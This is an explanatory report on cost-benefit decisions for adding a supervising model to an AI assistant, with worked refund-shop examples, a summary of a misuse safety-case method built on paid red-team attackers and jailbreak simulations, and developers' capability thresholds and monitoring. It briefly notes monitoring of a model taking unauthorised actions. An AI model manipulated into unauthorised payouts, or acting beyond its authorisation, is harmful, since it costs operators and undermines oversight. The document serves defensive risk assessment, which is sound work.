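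A shop could ask similar questions about a successful manipulation: how much more money it gets a customer than telling staff the same story by phone, how many orders it works on, how much skill it takes, and whether customers are already sharing it. If a customer has to argue for an hour to get a £10 credit, the fix can wait until the shop next revises its rules. The shop should switch off the refund tool that evening if a single pasted message gets any refund under £100 approved and is already on a public forum.

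## When the risk justifies the layer

A supervising model is worth having if it prevents more loss than it causes. An operator can estimate both amounts per conversation and compare them.

### The decision rule

Suppose five conversations in every 1,000 contain a manipulation attempt, and 5% of attempts fool the assistant. An unprotected assistant then fails in one conversation out of 4,000. If the supervising model catches 80% of those failures, it prevents one per 5,000 conversations. Multiplying by the average loss gives the benefit:

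benefit per conversation = share with an attempt × share of attempts that fool the assistant × share of those caught × loss per success

The assistant and the supervising model often fail on the same attempts, so the 80% has to be measured on attempts that already fooled the assistant, not taken from a published detection rate.

The cost has three parts:

cost per conversation = running cost + share wrongly refused × cost of each wrong refusal + fixed cost ÷ number of conversations

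The supervising model pays for itself when its benefit exceeds the sum of three costs. The running cost is what the operator pays for the extra model calls. A wrong refusal costs whatever it takes to correct, such as a few minutes of staff time, plus the lost profit from any customer who leaves. The fixed cost covers writing the constitution, preparing test conversations, paying testers and keeping everything up to date.

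The rule can also be used to choose between two supervising models. Waibl and colleagues compare one that detects 95% of attacks at a dollar per call with one that detects 90% at a tenth of a cent. Over a million conversations with one call each, the first would cost $999,000 more. If 250 attempts a year succeeded against the assistant, and both detection rates held for those attempts, the more expensive model would catch 12 or 13 more. Each additional catch would have to prevent about $80,000 in losses to justify the extra cost.

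### Two worked cases

The numbers in this table are illustrative. Both assistants have a million conversations a year:

| | Information assistant | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation attempts | 1,000 (1 per 1,000 conversations) | 5,000 (5 per 1,000) |
| Attempts that fool the assistant (5%) | 50 | 250 |
| Of those, caught by the supervising model (80%) | 40 | 200 |
| Running cost (£0.001 per conversation) | £1,000 | £1,000 |
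| Wrong refusals (0.5% of conversations, £1 each) | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Fixed cost | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Total cost | £56,000 | £56,000 |
| Loss per success at which the model breaks even | £1,400 | £280 |

The break-even loss is the total cost divided by the number of successful manipulations prevented. For the information assistant, this is £1,400, which is high because most people who trick it into saying something silly do no measurable damage. The average loss would reach £1,400 only if, say, one success in 100 caused a £140,000 problem. An operator that doesn't expect losses that large can leave the supervising model out. For the refund assistant, the break-even loss is only £280, which is a plausible average for a shop that sells furniture but not for one that sells £80 coats.

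The fixed cost makes up nearly 90% of the total in both cases, so the break-even loss depends heavily on the operator's size. With ten million conversations and the same fixed cost, the break-even losses fall to £275 and £55. A small operator could get a similar reduction by buying a ready-made guard. If that cut the fixed cost to £10,000, the break-even losses would be £400 and £80, provided the guard caught as much manipulation.

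The £1 for a wrong refusal is the least certain of the cost figures. It is based on the customer contacting staff and getting what she wanted. If one wrongly refused customer in 20 never came back, and each lost customer would have brought in £400 in future profit, the average cost of a wrong refusal would be over £20. At £20, the refund assistant's break-even loss rises from £280 to £755.

An operator that doesn't know how many people try to manipulate its assistant can use a shorter version of the rule, which needs only the yearly loss:

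yearly loss from successful manipulation × share caught > yearly cost

At break-even, each assistant loses £70,000 a year without the supervising model, the information assistant through 50 large losses and the refund assistant through 250 smaller ones.

### What a £50 cap changes

Suppose only the refund assistant's written instructions enforce the shop's refund limit, so people who fool the assistant take £300 each on average. The supervising model then prevents £60,000 of losses for £56,000, slightly more than it costs.

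Now suppose ordinary software stops the assistant from paying out more than £50 per order and sends larger refunds to staff. Each success costs at most £50, so the 200 successes that the supervising model would prevent are worth only £10,000. The cap has a cost too. If staff review 10,000 larger refunds a year at £2 each, and make no mistakes, the four possible arrangements compare like this:

| Arrangement | Losses to manipulation | Cost of protection | Total |
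|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £75,000 | £0 | £75,000 |
| Supervising model only | £15,000 | £56,000 | £71,000 |
| £50 cap only | £12,500 | £20,000 | £32,500 |
| Both | £2,500 | £76,000 | £78,500 |

The cap alone is by far the cheapest arrangement, and using both the cap and the supervising model costs more than using neither. The cap stays cheaper than the supervising model until staff have to review about 29,000 refunds a year. Adding the supervising model to the cap would make sense only for an operator that has more than 12.5 million conversations a year or could get the model for a fixed cost below £4,000.

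This result holds only when the loss is money that software can count. For example, the cap wouldn't stop the refund assistant from revealing a customer's address.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule treats the attempt rate and the catch rate as fixed, but both change when attackers learn, so an operator should consider the worst case as well as the average year. Suppose someone finds a message that fools both models and posts it online on a Friday evening, and 2,000 people use it before staff return on Monday. The supervising model's 80% catch rate was measured on older attacks and doesn't apply to this one. The shop loses £600,000 at £300 per person, or £100,000 with the £50 cap. A limit on the assistant's total daily payments would reduce the loss further.

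The estimates are also rough, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If attempts could be from 1 to 10 per 1,000 conversations, the share that succeed from 1% to 10%, and the share caught from 40% to 90%, the break-even loss could be anywhere from £62 to £14,000. Those ranges are plausible for an operator that has never tested its assistant.

The operator may not know its losses either, because a successful liar looks like an honest customer. It can estimate them by having staff check a random sample of paid refunds against the warehouse's records. If they check 500 and find two that the shop should not have paid, the true share is probably between 0.05% and 1.4%. That range is wide, but if the shop's refunds are small, it may be enough to decide whether a supervising model is justified.

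The average loss is a nearly useless guide when a single successful manipulation could be catastrophic, because the decision then depends on probabilities too small to measure from experience. For example, misuse of an assistant might cause £1 billion of damage. If the chance of that is one in 10,000 a year, the average yearly loss is £100,000, and a supervising model that catches 80% saves £80,000, more than its £56,000 cost. If the chance is one in 100,000, the average loss is £10,000, and the same model saves only £8,000.

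### A safety case for catastrophic misuse

Some developers may face this problem with models that could help people make weapons. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much work the safeguards create for an attacker and using that to estimate the risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system keeps risk below a stated level. The paper's safety case covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend over two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

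The method goes through these steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need.
2. Paid attackers try to get the requests answered. The developer records how many each attacker has completed as the hours pass, and scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).
3. The developer adds time for safeguards that it tests separately. For example, it doesn't ban the attackers' accounts but tells them when it would have, and adds the time that another team needed to get a new account.
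4. It combines the results into a curve that relates time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests answered.
5. A model of attackers' behaviour, which Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, converts the curve into a yearly risk.

The last step uses this formula:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people persist before giving up, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who persists for time t. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across patient and impatient people.

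The developer calculates the risk with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with a guarded one. Only p(t) changes. For the guarded assistant, it follows from the attackers' results:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

A novice who needs r answers and can use Q of them a day would take r/Q days with an unguarded assistant. Safeguards add E(r) days, which the novice spends looking for ways around them. This delay doesn't change the chance of success for a novice who keeps going, but the novice may give up first.

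With some invented numbers, suppose half of novices give up after 30 days and half after 90, and that the safeguards triple the time everything takes:

| Chance of success | Gives up after 30 days | Gives up after 90 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | 2% | 1.25% |
| Unguarded assistant | 4% | 10% | 7% |
| Guarded assistant | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |

A novice makes as much progress in 90 days with the guarded assistant as in 30 days with the unguarded one, so the chance of success is 4% in both cases. The unguarded assistant adds 5.75 percentage points to the average chance of success, and the guarded one adds 1.25. The developer can multiply each increase by the number of attempts and the damage a success would cause, then compare the result with the limit it set in advance.

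Unlike the simple rule, this can take into account results such as the 1,736 hours that testers spent on Cunningham and colleagues' final system. A supervising model that someone eventually beats can still reduce the risk a lot if beating it takes longer than most people are willing to spend.

Safeguards can weaken after release, so Clymer and colleagues add three policies. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. After release, it keeps paying attackers to look for weaknesses, including by searching the internet and buying jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimate is heading for the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month, before the risk reaches it. To check that a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In their example, the risk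 took three months to cross the limit because novices still needed time to do the work.

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Experts still have to guess the number of attempts, the damage and people's persistence, so the uncertainty about rare disasters remains. But the method shows which guesses the conclusion depends on, and it replaces one of them, the effect of the safeguards, with a measurement. The measurement works only if the paid attackers are at least as capable as real ones. They also should not own shares in the developer, which would give them a reason to fail.

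The method suits harms that need many answers over weeks. Clymer and colleagues say that it is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause harm, and they leave fast-moving harms as an open question. Refund fraud moves fast, but the shop can still apply the idea behind the simulation by estimating how much it would lose between the day its defences fail and the day it reacts. If the assistant can pay out at most £5,000 a day in total and staff check the log every morning, the estimated loss is about £5,000.

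### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

In practice, leading AI developers decide how much protection a model needs mainly by what it can do. They test it for dangerous abilities before release and require stronger safeguards if it crosses a threshold, so they don't have to estimate the number of attackers first.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two such thresholds, High and Critical. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had designated Critical in cybersecurity. A model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

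To assess Astra's risk, OpenAI relied partly on trials in which its experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, gave less alarming results: Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges of the hardest kind, which were based on real software and hardware, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI applied the Critical safeguards anyway. It had already tightened its controls, delaying parts of the model's development, when it thought Astra might reach the Critical threshold.

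The safeguards differ according to who is using the model:

| Who | Main safeguards or access |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own staff and training runs | Encrypted model files, stricter isolation, safety tests before internal use, and monitoring that alerts a person |
| Ordinary users | Training to refuse harmful cyber requests, classifiers, and monitoring whenever the model uses tools |
| Accounts assessed as higher risk | Refusal of a wider range of requests, and monitoring that takes in more context |
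| A small group of testers, then members of a programme called Daybreak Blue | Access for advanced security work |

According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses even to write code that demonstrates a flaw. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get the model first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT customers and developers.

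The monitoring of tool use counts as a supervising model here, although OpenAI added it mainly because Astra might take unauthorised actions without being manipulated. Classifiers read the model's reasoning and actions, and stop actions that look unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before it continues, while a task started through a developer's own software stops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the monitoring comes at "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. OpenAI also warns that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks not obviously connected to security. It accepts this compute use and disruption at the Critical level, though the refund shop would not.

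The same model is only High in biology and chemistry. There, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help with known severe threats, and Critical means that it could help experts develop new ones. Astra passed OpenAI's indicative level on three of the four tests for High and on none of the four current tests for Critical. Such results can depend on how OpenAI counts refusals. On one set of 60 questions, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the indicative level of 80%, but scored 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Counting refusals this way is a sensible precaution, since a jailbreak might get the answers that the model withheld.

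At the High level, OpenAI relies on refusals, blocks and account bans to slow people down. It worries less about a single bad answer getting through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. Clymer and colleagues' method depends on much the same assumption.

Anthropic also varies its safeguards by user. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, with extra safeguards on the version for general use, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns known weapons, and its higher one, CB-2, concerns new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and admitted that the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

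A threshold can therefore leave a lot to the judgement of the developer, who also defines it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to AI companies' documents, records a revision to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The earlier wording focused on help for teams with experts and moderate resources. The new wording covers models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing the best specialists sounds harder than helping a team that already has experts, so fewer models might meet the threshold.

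An ordinary operator can set thresholds based on what its assistant can do. The shop might require no supervising model while the assistant only reads help pages, a cap on refunds once it can pay them, and both a cap and a supervising model before it can open customers' records. Staff can apply such a rule without knowing how many people will attack the assistant. But thresholds ignore cost, so the shop should still calculate whether each one is worth the money. Requiring a supervising model for every assistant with a refund tool would have left the shop that capped refunds £46,000 a year worse off.

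### What public bodies ask for

The British government published guidance for its own departments on 8 September 2026. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) asks a team to give each risk a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact, then multiply them. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 5%, and 5 means above 80%. For financial losses, the impact scores are:

| Score | Loss |
|---|---|
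| 1, negligible | Under £10,000 |
| 2, minor | £10,000 to £50,000 |
| 3, moderate | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| 4, major | £200,000 to £1 million |
| 5, catastrophic | Over £1 million |

If the refund shop scored a year's losses this way, its unprotected assistant would get 15, because a moderate loss of £75,000 is almost certain. Adding either the supervising model or the cap would cut the score to 10, and both together would cut it to 5. The two protections look equal on this score, and the combination looks best even though it is the most expensive of the four arrangements. But the guidance also tells teams to weigh possible treatments against their costs, and the decision rule is one way to do that.

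Multiplying the scores works badly for disasters. A 4% chance of losing £100 million scores 5, the same as a near-certain loss of £5,000. The team would have to notice this and treat the disaster separately, perhaps with a safety case.

Before choosing how to treat a risk, an organisation is supposed to decide how much risk it will tolerate, on a scale from "averse" to "eager". On the security part of the scale, an averse organisation has no tolerance for prompt injection that causes loss or damage. Nobody has found a complete defence, so such an organisation could hardly let an assistant act on emails from strangers. A "cautious" organisation accepts limited risks with appropriate protection, as the shop with a cap does.

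The toolkit lists four kinds of treatment, which give the shop more options than a second model or a cap. The shop could avoid the risk by not connecting the refund tool, limit it with either kind of protection, transfer some of it to a supplier or insurer, or accept it. The guidance also recommends a plan for responding when something goes wrong, which it says people often overlook. Its security suggestions include robust models, authentication and throttling (limiting how fast someone can make requests), but it doesn't tell departments to add a supervising model.

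The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is mainly for companies that provide the models, not shops that rent an assistant, and none of the four systemic risks it names resembles a dishonest refund. Waibl and colleagues list those risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation (of people, not of assistants); and loss of control. They matched their test categories to the first three, so a provider can use the BELLS-O results as evidence of how well a guard covers those risks.

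### When to decide again

The toolkit suggests reassessing risks when the underlying model changes and after each stage of a trial. The shop's note on leaving the model out named other triggers, and the decision rule shows which terms each one alters:

| Change | What it alters | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Loss per success | Work out the most that one misled action could cost |
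| Access to new data | Loss per success, and attempts if outsiders can write the text | Count the people whose records one success could expose |
| More users | Number of attempts, and fixed cost per conversation | Recalculate with the new traffic |
| A successful attack | Share that fool the assistant, and share caught | Repeat the attack, with variations, against both models |

New data access can justify a supervising model even if the assistant gains no power to act. Suppose the information assistant starts answering questions about people's accounts, and investigating each leaked record costs £2,000. That is more than the assistant's break-even loss of £1,400, so the supervising model would now pay for itself. Software that gives the assistant only the logged-in person's records would probably be better still.

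A supervising model can become worth adding as a business grows, even if the assistant doesn't change. The shop with the £50 cap couldn't justify one at a million conversations a year, but it could at 13 million if the fixed cost stayed the same.

One successful attack is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed, but staff can search old conversations for the same wording to see whether it worked before. If the attack also got past a supervising model, the catch rate in the original calculation is out of date, and the testers need to measure it again with the new attack included.

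The operator can also watch its losses directly. For the refund assistant, the supervising model breaks even when manipulation costs £70,000 a year, or about £5,800 a month. The shop should set its alert threshold lower, perhaps at £3,000 of confirmed losses in a month, because staff will find only some of the refunds that customers lied to get.
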